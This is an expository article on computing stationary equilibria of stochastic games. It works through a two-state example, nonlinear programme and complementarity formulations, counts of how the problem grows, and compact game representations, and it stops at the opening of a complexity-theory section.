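# Computing Equilibria of Large Stochastic Games: How the Problem Grows and How Sparse Methods Keep It Tractable

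## Stochastic games and the joint problem that defines an equilibrium

A stochastic game models several players who act repeatedly in a situation that their own actions change. In every round the game is in one of a set of states. Each player picks an action without seeing the others' choices and collects a reward that depends on the state and on everyone's actions. The game then moves at random to its next state, with probabilities that depend on the same actions. Fleets that fish a common stock play such a game, and so do firms that advertise against each other year after year. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and *A formula for the value of a stochastic game* (Attia and Oliu-Barton, 2018) describes it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Computer scientists usually call it a Markov game. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in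 Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) lists wireless communication, transport, energy markets and security among its uses.

Solving such a game usually means finding an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own. This is hard because an action affects the next state as well as the current reward, and the value of the next state depends on what every player will do there. An equilibrium therefore solves one joint problem whose unknowns are every player's strategy and value in every state.

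### A game with two states

A stochastic game has N players, S states and A actions for each player in each state. It also has rewards, probabilities P(s′|s,a) of moving from state s to state s′ after the players take actions a, and a discount factor β between 0 and 1. A reward t rounds ahead counts βᵗ times as much as one today. Shapley's version had a positive chance of stopping in every round instead of a discount factor, and Raghavan notes in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that the analysis is equivalent. A β of 3/4 corresponds to a one-in-four chance that any given round is the last.

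Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, give an example small enough to work by hand, with two players, two states and β = 3/4. Only player 1 has a choice in state 1, and only player 2 has one in state 2. The player with the choice can keep the game in the current state or send it to the other.

| State | Who chooses | Action | Reward to player 1 | Reward to player 2 | Next state |
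|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Player 1 | send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A stationary strategy gives the probability of each action in each state, regardless of what happened before. πᵢ(s,a) denotes the probability that player i takes action a in state s, and π denotes all these probabilities together. In the example, π is determined by p, the probability that player 1 sends, and q, the probability that player 2 sends.

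Once every player has a stationary strategy, each state has a value for each player, namely the discounted reward that the player can expect from there onwards. The values satisfy a recursion:

vᵢ(s) = rᵢ(s,π) + β Σₛ′ P(s′|s,π) vᵢ(s′)

Here rᵢ(s,π) is player i's expected reward in state s under π, and P(s′|s,π) is the transition probability. For a given π, this is a set of S linear equations per player, with the unique solution vᵢ = (I − βP)⁻¹rᵢ. Herings and Peeters (2000), in *Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, point out that the inverse's entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ in a game that starts from s. If both players in the example always keep, the game never leaves its starting state. Player 1 then has values 1/(1−β) = 4 in state 1 and 12 in state 2, and player 2 has values 0 in state 1 and 4 in state 2.

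A stationary equilibrium is a set of stationary strategies, one per player, such that no player can raise their own value in any state by switching to another strategy while the others keep theirs. Economists call it a Markov perfect equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by switching. We only need to check switches to other stationary strategies, because a player whose opponents all play stationary strategies faces a Markov decision process, the one-player version of the game, which always has an optimal stationary strategy.

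It is not an equilibrium for both players always to keep. Player 1 would do better to send the game to state 2 and collect 3 a round there, which is worth 3/4 × 12 = 9 today instead of 4. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send the game back, since alternating between the states is worth 36/7, about 5.1, to player 2 in state 2, against 4 for keeping. If player 2 always sends the game back, player 1's best reply is to stay in state 1 and keep. Player 2 then does best by keeping too, which returns the players to both always keeping. In the only stationary equilibrium, both players randomise, with p = 2/3 and q = 5/12. Player 1's values are then 4 and 16/3, and player 2's are 16/3 and 4.

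Fink and Takahashi independently proved in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary equilibrium, but their result does not provide a way to find it.

### Why opposed interests make the problem easier

For two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, Shapley's proof also provides a method for computing the value of each state. The method starts with a guessed value for every state. For each state, it then sets up a one-round game in which the players receive today's reward plus β times the guessed value of the state they move to next. A one-round zero-sum game has a single value, which is the amount that one player can guarantee getting and the other can keep them from exceeding. That value becomes the new guess for the state, and the process repeats.

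Raghavan works through a game with discount factor β = 1/2 in which one state ends play with a reward of zero. In the other state, the players pick a row and a column of a two-by-two matrix. Matching choices give a reward of 3 or 1 and keep the game in this second state, while a mismatch gives zero and ends play. If v is the estimated value of the second state, the one-round game has 3 + v/2 and 1 + v/2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Starting from v = 0 and repeatedly replacing v with the value of the one-round game gives 3/4, then 297/304 (about 0.977), then about 1.043, with a limit of (−4 + 2√13)/3, about 1.07.

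The updating converges from any starting guess. If two guesses differ by at most d, the entries of the one-round games differ by at most βd, and so do the values of those games. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most β. Updating a state requires only the current guesses and that state's rewards and transition probabilities, so a computer can process the states one at a time. The method converges slowly when β is near 1, but each round still takes little computation.

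The argument no longer holds with general-sum rewards, where one player's gain need not be another's loss. A one-round general-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so "the value of the one-round game" is no longer well defined. One can still choose an equilibrium by some rule, and machine learning researchers tried many such rules. In the keep-or-send game, when updating starts from values of zero, player 1 keeps in the first round, sends in the next two, keeps in the next three and then sends again. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that the values never converge to those of the equilibrium, whichever selection rule one uses.

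In equilibrium, player 1's values are 4 in state 1 and 16/3 in state 2, so in state 1 keeping is worth 1 + 3/4 × 4 = 4 and sending is worth 3/4 × 16/3 = 4. Player 1 is indifferent, so these values are compatible with any p. Player 2's choice in state 2 determines that p is 2/3, because at any other p player 2 would prefer one action there and stop randomising. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for each game of this type there is another, with different rewards, in which every action has the same equilibrium value as in the original but the equilibrium strategies differ, so the strategies cannot be recovered from those values alone.

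Their game was specially constructed, but the problem is fairly common in other games. In 26% of randomly generated two-player games with simultaneous moves, ten states and three actions, none of the updating rules they tried reached a stationary equilibrium, and convergence became rarer as the number of states rose. They note that keeping state values alongside action values might avoid the impossibility. Prasad, Prashanth and Bhatnagar (2014) take a related approach in *Actor-Critic Algorithms for Learning Nash Equilibria in N-player General-Sum Games*, searching for values and strategies together.

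### The Filar–Vrieze programme

The standard way to pose that joint search is as a nonlinear programme, which minimises one function subject to constraints. Later authors mostly cite a two-player version from a textbook by Filar and Vrieze, but Filar, Schultz and colleagues (1991) had already proved the formulation for any number of players in *Nonlinear programming and stationary equilibria in stochastic games*.

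The unknowns are all the values v and all the strategy probabilities π. For any choice of them, write Qᵢ(s,a) for the worth to player i of taking action a in state s when the others follow π:

Qᵢ(s,a) = rᵢ(s,a,π₋ᵢ) + β Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a,π₋ᵢ) vᵢ(s′)

where π₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everybody except player i. The programme is then to minimise

f(v,π) = Σᵢ Σₛ [ vᵢ(s) − rᵢ(s,π) − β Σₛ′ P(s′|s,π) vᵢ(s′) ]

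subject to three sets of constraints:

(a) Qᵢ(s,a) ≤ vᵢ(s) for every player, state and action;

(b) Σₐ πᵢ(s,a) = 1 for every player and state;

(c) πᵢ(s,a) ≥ 0 for every player, state and action.

Each bracket in f is the gap between the value that v assigns to a state and the return that π would produce from that state if v gave the values of the states that follow. Constraints (b) and (c) ensure that π consists of valid probabilities. Constraint (a) prevents any single action from being worth more than the state's value. Each bracket averages the gap over the actions the player uses, so (a) also keeps every bracket, and therefore f, at zero or above.

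For the keep-or-send game the unknowns are four values and the two probabilities p and q. Constraint (a) for player 1 becomes

v₁(1) ≥ 1 + ¾v₁(1), v₁(1) ≥ ¾v₁(2), v₁(2) ≥ (1 − q)(3 + ¾v₁(2)) + q·¾v₁(1)

and for player 2

v₂(2) ≥ 1 + ¾v₂(2), v₂(2) ≥ ¾v₂(1), v₂(1) ≥ (1 − p)·¾v₂(1) + p(3 + ¾v₂(2)).

The problem is nonlinear because it multiplies q by player 1's values and p by player 2's. With two players, the constraints are quadratic and the objective is cubic; each additional player raises the degree. In 1986, Breton and co-workers published a different formulation that keeps the constraints linear, so only the objective is nonlinear.

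A feasible point, meaning one that satisfies all the constraints, is an equilibrium exactly when f = 0. If π is an equilibrium and v holds its values, every player is playing optimally in the Markov decision process that the others' strategies create. So v satisfies the recursion, no action gives a player more than v, and every bracket is zero. Conversely, if a feasible point has f = 0, every bracket must be zero because none can be negative, so v consists of the true values of π. By (a), a player who deviates for one round and then returns to π gains nothing. Applying the same inequality repeatedly shows that deviating for any finite number of rounds gains nothing either, and discounting extends this result to deviations that never end.

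In practice a solver stops when the objective is a small positive number instead of zero. Filar and colleagues prove that a feasible point with objective γ is an ε-equilibrium with ε at most γ/(1−β). The brackets are non-negative and add up to γ, so none exceeds γ. So v overstates the return of π by at most γ in any one round, and by at most γ(1 + β + β² + …) = γ/(1−β) over all rounds. By (a), v is at least as large as any return a player could get by deviating, so no player can gain more than γ/(1−β) by deviating.

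The bound lets anyone use the objective value to certify an approximate equilibrium, but it weakens as players become more patient. The multiplier 1/(1−β) is 4 at β = 3/4 and 100 at β = 0.99, so γ must be much smaller to give the same guarantee. In a large game, γ also adds up many small gaps. The proof needs only the largest bracket, so dividing that bracket by 1−β gives a tighter bound without extra computation. In either case, ε measures how much a player could gain, not the distance to an equilibrium. Prasad and Bhatnagar (2015), in *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, interpret the theorem as placing the point in a small neighbourhood of an equilibrium. The theorem doesn't prove this, because strategies that leave little to gain can still be some distance from any exact equilibrium. For players who care about their long-run average reward instead of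 a discounted sum, even the bound on gains no longer holds, as Filar and colleagues point out.

Prasad and Bhatnagar show that driving the gaps to zero is not enough without constraint (a). For any strategies, solving the linear recursion for their values makes every bracket in f zero. For example, when both players always keep, the values 4 and 12 for player 1 and 0 and 4 for player 2 give f = 0, although player 1 would gain 5 by sending. Without (a), f also has no lower bound, because subtracting a constant c from every value lowers f by N·S·c(1−β).

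With (a) restored, the flaw in "both always keep" shows up in the objective. The second inequality for player 1 requires v₁(1) to be at least 9, so the lowest feasible objective for these strategies is 9 − (1 + ¾ × 9) = 1.25, and the bound is 1.25/(1 − ¾) = 5. Player 1 can gain exactly 5 by changing strategy, so no general bound of this form could be smaller.

### What a solver can recognise

Only the global minimum of the programme, with f = 0, is an equilibrium. Most algorithms for nonlinear programmes use slopes, and slopes give local information. What such an algorithm can recognise is a KKT point, after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker: a feasible point that meets the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. Write every constraint in the form gⱼ ≤ 0, treating an equality as a pair of inequalities. The conditions ask for multipliers λⱼ ≥ 0, one per constraint, with

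∇f + Σⱼ λⱼ∇gⱼ = 0 and λⱼgⱼ = 0 for every j.

The first equation means that any direction that lowers f to first order is blocked by a constraint. The second means that only constraints that hold with equality can block it.

Zero-sum games are again easier. The survey *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that every local minimum of the corresponding two-player zero-sum programme is a global one. Prasad and colleagues stress that this fails for general-sum games even with two players, and a KKT point there need not be an equilibrium. If a solver stops at a KKT point where f is well above zero, the user can tell from that value that it has not found an equilibrium.

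### The same conditions as pairs and as equations

Prasad and Bhatnagar rewrite the objective in a way that shows where its value comes from. Let gᵢ(s,a) = vᵢ(s) − Qᵢ(s,a) be the amount by which an action falls short of the value of the state. Then f is the sum, over all players, states and actions, of πᵢ(s,a) × gᵢ(s,a). No factor in these products is negative at a feasible point, so the sum is zero only if every product is. An equilibrium is therefore a solution of

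πᵢ(s,a) ≥ 0, gᵢ(s,a) ≥ 0, πᵢ(s,a)·gᵢ(s,a) = 0, Σₐ πᵢ(s,a) = 1

for all players, states and actions. This is a complementarity problem: in each pair of non-negative quantities, at least one must be zero. In ordinary terms, a player uses an action only if no other action is better. At "both always keep", with v₁(1) raised to 9, a single pair breaks the rule. Player 1 keeps with probability 1, and keeping falls short by 1.25, which is the whole of the objective.

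Herings and Peeters derive the same system from each player's own decision problem. They hold the opponents' strategies constant, write down the player's first-order conditions, and eliminate the multipliers on the value equations. This gives the list above for that player, with gᵢ(s,a) as the loss from a one-time switch to action a. These conditions are necessary and sufficient for a single player's problem, so combining the lists of all N players characterises the equilibria exactly. The KKT conditions of the joint programme are weaker because they come from minimising one sum over all players' strategies and values together, and no player in the game is minimising that sum.

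In some special classes of game, the shortfalls are linear in the unknowns or can be made so. Finding an equilibrium is then a linear complementarity problem, in which we are given a vector q and a matrix M and must find non-negative vectors z and w such that w = q + Mz and zᵀw = 0. Raghavan describes how games in which only one player controls the transitions reduce to this form, which Lemke's pivoting algorithm then solves in finitely many steps. In general, the products of strategies and values prevent this reduction.

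Other solvers require a system of equations with no inequalities. If we know which actions the players use with positive probability, we can set the shortfalls of those actions and the probabilities of all other actions to zero. In the keep-or-send game, every player uses every action, so the six inequalities above become six equations in six unknowns. The first equation for player 1 gives v₁(1) = 4, the second gives v₁(2) = 16/3, and the third becomes 16/3 = 7 − 4q, so q = 5/12. Player 1's equations therefore determine player 2's strategy, and player 2's equations give p = 2/3 in the same way.

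In a larger game, nobody knows in advance which actions are in use, and there are too many combinations to try them all. One remedy is to write both members of a pair in terms of a single new unknown x, setting the probability to max(0,x)² and the shortfall to max(0,−x)². At least one of them is then always zero, and both are differentiable in x. Herings and Peeters use a change of variables to make their system differentiable everywhere. This lets them apply a homotopy method, which follows a path of solutions from an easy problem to the hard one.

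Deng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, use yet another form, in which the strategies are the only unknowns. They compute v from π through the recursion and define an update that shifts probability towards actions that do better than the current value:

f(π)ᵢ(s,a) = [πᵢ(s,a) + max(0, Qᵢ(s,a) − vᵢ(s))] / [1 + Σ_b max(0, Qᵢ(s,b) − vᵢ(s))]

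Here f maps strategies to strategies and is unrelated to the programme's objective. When both players always keep, sending beats the value of state 1 by 5, so the update raises player 1's probability of sending from 0 to 5/6. The equilibria are exactly the strategies that the update leaves unchanged. Deng and colleagues use the equation π = f(π) to prove theorems about existence and difficulty, but repeating the update is not a reliable way to compute an equilibrium.

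The standard way to solve a differentiable system is Newton's method, which repeatedly replaces the equations with their linear approximation at the current point and moves to the solution of that approximation. The approximation needs the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of every equation with respect to every unknown. Prasad and colleagues dismiss Newton's method for the Filar–Vrieze programme because the second-derivative matrix of the objective has zeros on its diagonal and is therefore indefinite. But an indefinite matrix can still have an inverse. Indefiniteness means that a Newton step is not guaranteed to lead downhill in a minimisation, which doesn't matter when the method is applied to a system of equations. The method can fail there for other reasons, chiefly a poor starting point.

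The Jacobian of the six equations of the keep-or-send game is a six-by-six matrix. At the equilibrium, the rows for player 1's equations are (1/4, 0, 0), (1, −3/4, 0) and (−5/16, 9/16, 4) in the columns for v₁(1), v₁(2) and q, and zero in the other three columns. Player 2's rows have the same pattern. Twelve of the 36 entries are non-zero, because each equation involves only one player's values and, at most, the opponent's probability in a single state.

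## Counting variables, constraints and payoffs

The keep-or-send game reduces to six equations because it has two states and only one player has a choice in each. For other games, we can find the size of the joint problem by counting the unknowns and constraints in the Filar–Vrieze programme. With N players, S states and A actions per player, the programme has NS values (one per player and state) and NSA probabilities (one per player, state and action), or NS(1 + A) unknowns in total. Constraint (a), which stops any action from being worth more than its state, gives one inequality per player, state and action. Constraint (c), which rules out negative probabilities, gives the same number, for a total of 2NSA inequalities. Constraint (b), which makes each player's probabilities in a state add up to one, gives NS equalities.

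A solver also needs the game's payoffs and transition probabilities. In each state the players can combine their actions in Aᴺ ways, and each combination has a reward for every player, so the payoff tables hold N·S·Aᴺ entries. Each combination also has a probability for each possible next state, which adds at most S²·Aᴺ entries. Most games need far fewer transition entries, because only a few states can follow any given state.

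| Part of the problem | Count | 2 players, 10 states, 3 actions | 8 players, 10 states, 3 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | NS | 20 | 80 |
| Probabilities | NSA | 60 | 240 |
| Inequalities | 2NSA | 120 | 480 |
| Equalities | NS | 20 | 80 |
| Payoff entries | N·S·Aᴺ | 180 | 524,880 |
| Transition entries, at most | S²·Aᴺ | 900 | 656,100 |

Players often have more actions in some states than in others. The counts of unknowns and constraints still hold if SA stands for a player's total number of actions across all states. In the keep-or-send game, each player has three actions in total, two in one state and one in the other. The full programme has four values and six probabilities, and its four equalities leave six free unknowns: the four values, p and q.

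Prasad and Bhatnagar use the equalities in the same way to shrink the general programme. For each player and state, they drop one probability and recover it as one minus the sum of the others, which leaves NSA unknowns. The number of inequalities stays at 2NSA because the dropped probability still cannot be negative, which means the others must sum to at most one.

Other formulations give different totals. A complementarity problem with a separate unknown for each action's shortfall has NS(1 + 2A) unknowns. Dang, Herings and Li (2022), in *An Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Stationary Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, start from a system of this kind and replace each probability and its shortfall with a single variable, which brings the count back to NS(1 + A). Dearing and Blevins (2021), in *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of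 Dynamic Discrete Games*, use a version common in economics, where each firm also receives a private random shock to its profit from every action. The distribution of the shocks gives formulas for the choice probabilities and the value of a state, so the only unknowns are the NSA values of the individual actions. Their method solves one linear system for all players, which takes somewhat more computing time in large games than an older estimator that solves a smaller system for each player separately. The choice of formulation matters little for growth, since the largest of these totals is at most three times the smallest.

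### What grows, and how fast

The number of unknowns grows roughly in proportion to the number of states, S, and the number of actions, A. If the set of states stays the same, an extra player adds only S(1 + A) unknowns.

The payoff tables grow much faster than the number of variables, because each extra player multiplies the number of entries in every player's table by A, the number of actions. In an example from Dang and colleagues with five states and five actions, adding a sixth player raises the number of variables from 150 to 180, but the number of payoffs per player and state rises from 5⁵ = 3,125 to 5⁶ = 15,625. They call this a "data explosion" and say it is why they tested nothing larger than five players, eight states and eight actions. At that size, each player has 8⁵ = 32,768 payoffs in every state.

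Large tables increase computing time as well as memory use. To value an action, a solver averages over all Aᴺ⁻¹ combinations of the other players' actions, and every inequality in (a) contains such an average. Prasad and colleagues note that the work per step grows exponentially with N both in the homotopy method and in their own algorithm for games with known transition probabilities. They also propose an algorithm that learns from play. It observes one combination of actions per round and never computes the average, so its work per step is only linear in N. They caution against judging an algorithm by its work per step alone, and learning from samples can take many steps.

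The number of states, S, can grow exponentially with the number of facts each state records, because each new fact multiplies the number of possible states. With K yes-or-no facts there are 2ᴷ states. With one of L conditions for each of N players there are Lᴺ, so S is exponential in N, although the joint problem is still linear in S. For example, a model that records one of ten capacity levels for each firm has 100,000 states with five firms and a million with six, or fewer if the firms are interchangeable.

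### A terrain game counted by hand

Prasad and Bhatnagar tested their solver on a game in which two agents collect objects from a square grid. Both agents know where the objects are. In each round, each agent targets its own cell or a neighboring one, including diagonal neighbors. It then lands on one of these cells at random, with probability proportional to 2⁻ᵈ, where d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from the target. For example, an agent that tries to stay in a corner succeeds with probability 4/9, moves to each of the two adjoining cells with probability 2/9, and moves to the diagonal one with probability 1/9. The agents move independently. An agent gains 1 for reaching an object and loses 1/2 for landing on the other agent's cell. The game ends when the agents have collected every object.

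A state records each agent's position and whether each object has been collected. The version that Prasad and Bhatnagar simulated has a 4×4 grid with objects in two of the corners. This would give 16 × 16 × 4 = 1,024 combinations, but many cannot occur. An agent that reaches an object collects it, so no agent ever stands on an uncollected one. A single terminal state also replaces all the combinations in which both objects have been collected.

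With both objects still in place, each agent can be on 14 cells, which gives 14² = 196 states. With only the first object collected, each agent can be on 15 cells, giving 15² = 225, and the same goes for the second object. The total is

14² + 15² + 15² + 1 = 647 states.

An agent has 4 possible targets from a corner, 6 from any other edge cell and 9 from an interior cell. Over the whole grid that adds up to 4×4 + 8×6 + 4×9 = 100. Leaving out the corner of one uncollected object reduces the sum to 96, and leaving out two corners reduces it to 92. The other agent's position is also part of the state, so each of these choices occurs once for every cell where the other agent can be. One agent's actions, added up over all states, therefore number

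92×14 + 2×96×15 + 1 = 4,169.

The final 1 is the only action in the terminal state. With two agents, the programme has 2×647 + 2×4,169 = 9,632 variables and 4×4,169 = 16,676 inequalities. Both totals match those Prasad and Bhatnagar report. The programme also has 1,294 equalities, and if the solver uses them to eliminate probabilities, 8,338 variables remain. The method they use solves a linear system at every step, and each inequality adds a row and a column to that system's matrix.

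Each player's payoff table has an entry for each combination of the two agents' actions. There are 92² combinations over all positions with both objects in place and 96² with one left, so the table has 92² + 2×96² + 1 = 26,897 entries. A full transition table would have 647 times as many, about 17.4 million. Most would be zero, because an agent can land on at most nine cells, so at most 81 pairs of positions can follow any state.

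Prasad and Bhatnagar give counts only for this version. The other rows of the next table apply the same rules to larger games, with every object in a corner.

| Grid, agents, objects | States | Actions per agent, over all states | Variables | Inequalities | Payoff entries per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4, two, two | 647 | 4,169 | 9,632 | 16,676 | 26,897 |
| 4×4, two, three | 1,433 | 9,329 | 21,524 | 37,316 | 60,785 |
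| 8×8, two, two | 11,783 | 89,993 | 203,552 | 359,972 | 687,377 |
| 4×4, three, two | 9,495 | 61,233 | 212,184 | 367,398 | 2,548,161 |

Adding a third object slightly more than doubles the problem, because it adds a flag. Doubling the side of the grid gives four times as many cells and so about sixteen times as many pairs of positions. The number of variables grows by more, a factor of 21, because a larger grid has a smaller share of its cells on the edge, where agents have fewer choices, and loses a smaller share to the objects. Adding a third agent multiplies the number of states by nearly 15 and the number of variables by 22. The 8×8 game and the three-agent game therefore have about the same number of variables, but each player in the three-agent game has 3.7 times as many payoff entries.

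A grid with C cells, K objects and N agents has at most 2ᴷ·Cᴺ states. Even with no objects (K = 0), the number of states can be very large. The largest test game used by Prasad and colleagues has two players and 810,000 states, which is 900², the number of ways to place two agents on a 30×30 grid.

In Prasad and Bhatnagar's game, the numbers of variables and constraints grow exponentially with the number of agents and the number of objects. They grow only polynomially with the size of the grid, at roughly the fourth power of its side when there are two agents, and for a given set of states they grow linearly with the number of actions. Refining the grid therefore enlarges the problem much more slowly than adding agents does. Prasad and Bhatnagar write in their conclusion that the size of the problem "increases exponentially in the number of variables and the number of constraints", which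 is circular if taken literally, because those two numbers are the size of the problem.

### Describing a game without the full table

A full payoff table allows every combination of actions to have its own unrelated payoff, but few real games need that much freedom. In the terrain game, the agents move independently and by the same rule, so one small table describes all movement. For each cell and target, it lists the probability of landing on each neighbouring cell. On the 4×4 grid, this table has 4×4² + 8×6² + 4×9² = 676 numbers, compared with 17.4 million in the full transition table, and it does not grow when more agents join.

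A player's payoff also often depends on only a few other players. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) defines a graphical game as one in which each player has a set of neighbours and a payoff table that covers only the actions of that player and those neighbours. If every player has A actions, the table for a player with k neighbours has Aᵏ⁺¹ entries, regardless of the total number of players. With 20 players, five actions and three neighbours each, the tables have 20 × 5⁴ = 12,500 entries in total, compared with about 1.9 quadrillion for full tables.

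In a polymatrix game, each player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from separate two-player games, one with each neighbour. Even if all 20 players interact with one another, there are only 190 pairs, and two 5×5 tables for each pair come to 9,500 entries. The expected payoff of an action is also a sum of separate averages, one per neighbour, so a solver never has to go through the Aᴺ⁻¹ combinations. However, a polymatrix game cannot express some effects, such as a reward that a player gets only if two particular neighbours act together.

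How much an algorithm gains from this structure depends on how it represents the game. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) uses polymatrix games for its tests with many players because they are easy to generate with low treewidth, a measure of how far a network is from being a tree. Its algorithm works on a network derived from the payoff functions. If each player has one payoff function covering all their neighbours, that function links those neighbours in the derived network even if they never interact with one another. In one example, the original network is a tree, with a treewidth of one, but the derived network has a treewidth of three. Adding an artificial player for each pairwise interaction keeps the treewidth bounded. Each artificial player has only one action, so the new game is strategically equivalent to the original.

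Anonymous games also have small payoff tables, because a payoff depends only on the player's own action and on how many of the others choose each action. *Aggregate Fictitious Play for Learning in Anonymous Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)* (2025) replaces the list of the others' actions with a vector of counts. With six players and five actions, there are 126 possible count vectors for the other five players, so each player needs 5 × 126 = 630 payoffs instead of 15,625. For a fixed number of actions, the table grows polynomially with the number of players, not exponentially. The same paper shows that this shorter form also works when players randomise.

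These savings shrink the payoff tables but leave the number of states unchanged. *Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (2026) sets up dynamic games, in discrete or continuous time, in which each player interacts with only finitely many neighbours. Over several rounds, however, a player's reward depends on what happens to their neighbours, which depends on the neighbours' neighbours, and so on, so an equilibrium strategy generally responds to the whole state. If each of 20 players can be in one of two conditions, there are 2²⁰ states, about a million. With five actions per player, the joint problem has about 126 million unknowns, even if the payoff tables are small. Reducing that number also requires restricting the strategies, for example by having players respond only to nearby conditions, and the result may not be an equilibrium of the original game.

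### Game trees and the sequence form

Some games never return to an earlier position, so they can be drawn as a tree. Players may not see everything that the others do. The positions that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player has to choose the same way at all of them. The usual table for such a game, called its normal form, lists each player's complete plans, which name an action for every one of that player's information sets. The number of plans grows quickly, and a player with ten information sets and two actions at each has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them.

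The sequence form replaces plans with sequences of the player's own moves. Each sequence gets one unknown, the product of the probabilities of the moves in it. If players never forget what they knew or did, exactly one of a player's sequences leads to each of that player's information sets. The player in the example therefore has only 1 + 10×2 = 21 sequences, including the empty one.

Hou (2026), in *Two Sequence-Form Interior-Point Differentiable Path-Following Method to Compute Nash Equilibria*, writes out a small game in both ways. Player 1 chooses L or R and, after R, chooses S or T. The sequence probabilities x have to satisfy

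x(L) + x(R) = 1 and x(RS) + x(RT) = x(R).

In one of the game's equilibria, x(L) = 5/14, x(R) = 9/14, x(RS) = 3/14 and x(RT) = 6/14. These values satisfy the linear constraints x(L) + x(R) = 1 and x(RS) + x(RT) = x(R), one for each of player 1's information sets. Player 2 has two information sets with two actions at each, so both players have five sequences, counting the empty one. The sequence form saves nothing in a game this small, since its payoff table has 25 cells, compared with 12 for the normal form. However, only seven of the 25 cells hold non-zero payoffs, because a pair of sequences needs an entry only if some ending of the game produces both. The number of entries therefore never exceeds the number of endings, whereas the normal form has a cell for every pair of complete plans.

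The sequence form grows linearly with the size of the tree, which can itself grow exponentially. Hou tests two families of random games. In one, with three players and two actions at each information set, the system to solve about doubles in size with each further move, from 49 dimensions at a depth of five moves to 97, 193 and 385 at depths of six, seven and eight. In the other, the number of information sets grows linearly with depth, and the system grows only from 61 dimensions at depth 10 to 241 at depth 40.

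This is of limited use for a stochastic game, because play can keep revisiting the same states and the game tree never ends. Even stopping after T rounds would leave up to Aᴺᵀ histories of actions. A stationary strategy is itself a compact description, because it needs one rule per state instead of one per history.

### Random availability of actions

*Computing Equilibria in Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a third way to shorten a strategy. It covers games in which chance decides, before each play, which actions a player can use. For example, bad weather might keep a patrol ship out of part of its area. A strategy then has to cover every set of actions that might be available. With A actions there can be 2ᴬ − 1 such sets, which is 31 for five actions and over a million for twenty.

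Schwarz and colleagues prove that A numbers per player are enough for any required accuracy, provided that one player's available set gives no information about another's. Under this condition, only the overall frequency of each of a player's actions matters to opponents, so two strategies with the same frequencies are interchangeable, even if they respond differently to particular sets. The researchers show that one weight per action is enough to approximate any frequencies that a full strategy can achieve. The player plays each available action with a probability proportional to its weight.

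Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 can use all three actions half the time, and only paper and scissors otherwise. The weights are 1/2 for rock, 1/3 for paper and 1/6 for scissors, and player 1 uses these as probabilities when all three actions are available. When rock is unavailable, the remaining weights are in a ratio of two to one, so player 1 chooses paper with probability 2/3 and scissors with probability 1/3. On average, player 1 plays rock 1/4 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4, which are player 1's equilibrium frequencies.

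The match is not always exact. In a version of matching pennies, player 1 can always play heads but can play tails less than half the time. In equilibrium, player 1 plays tails whenever possible. A weight of zero on heads would produce that choice, but it would leave the player with no rule for when heads is the only option. The weight on heads therefore has to be slightly above zero, so the player occasionally plays heads when tails is available. Making the weight smaller brings the frequencies as close as desired to the equilibrium frequencies.

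This theorem is about writing a strategy down. To find an equilibrium, Schwarz and colleagues provide an algorithm for two-player zero-sum games. *Equilibrium Computation in Extensive-Form Games with Stochastic Action Sets* (Schwarz, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends both the theorem and the algorithm to game trees. Writing out such a tree in full means adding a chance move before each decision to draw the set of available actions, which can make the tree exponentially larger. The compact strategies stay polynomial in the size of the original tree, but action availability now has to be independent across information sets as well as players. Without independence, even an approximate equilibrium may have no short description.

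Neither paper deals with stochastic games that return to earlier states. The state of such a game can include each player's set of available actions, but with two players and five actions each, this could multiply the number of states by 31² = 961.

### Short descriptions and running time

A shorter description also changes what counts as a fast algorithm, because computer scientists measure running time against the length of the input. Going through every combination of actions takes time proportional to the length of a full payoff table, but exponential in the length of a polymatrix description of the same game. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) draws a related distinction between translations from one model to another that make a problem tractable and those that only restate it without making it easier.

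Sparse interaction can still make a partial solution easy to compute. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* gives polynomial-time algorithms for one-round graphical and polymatrix games in which the number of actions is fixed and at most two others affect each player's payoff. The algorithms assign arbitrary actions to a few players chosen to split the rest of the network into separate parts, then solve each part after the parts that influence it. The result meets the equilibrium conditions for all but a small fraction of the players, though those with arbitrary actions may still want to switch.

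## What complexity theory proves about the problem

The number of unknowns in a game does not alone determine how long the game takes to solve. Complexity theory studies how the running time of the best possible algorithm grows with the length of the input, measured on the worst input of each length. An algorithm counts as fast if its running time grows at most polynomially with that length.

Every discounted stochastic game has a stationary equilibrium, so the difficulty lies in finding one. NP-hard, the best-known label for hard problems, fits poorly here because it comes from yes-or-no questions, and the answer to whether an equilibrium exists is always yes. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined PPAD ("polynomial parity argument, directed"), a class for search problems of this kind, in which a solution is certain to exist.

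### Following a path through an exponentially large graph

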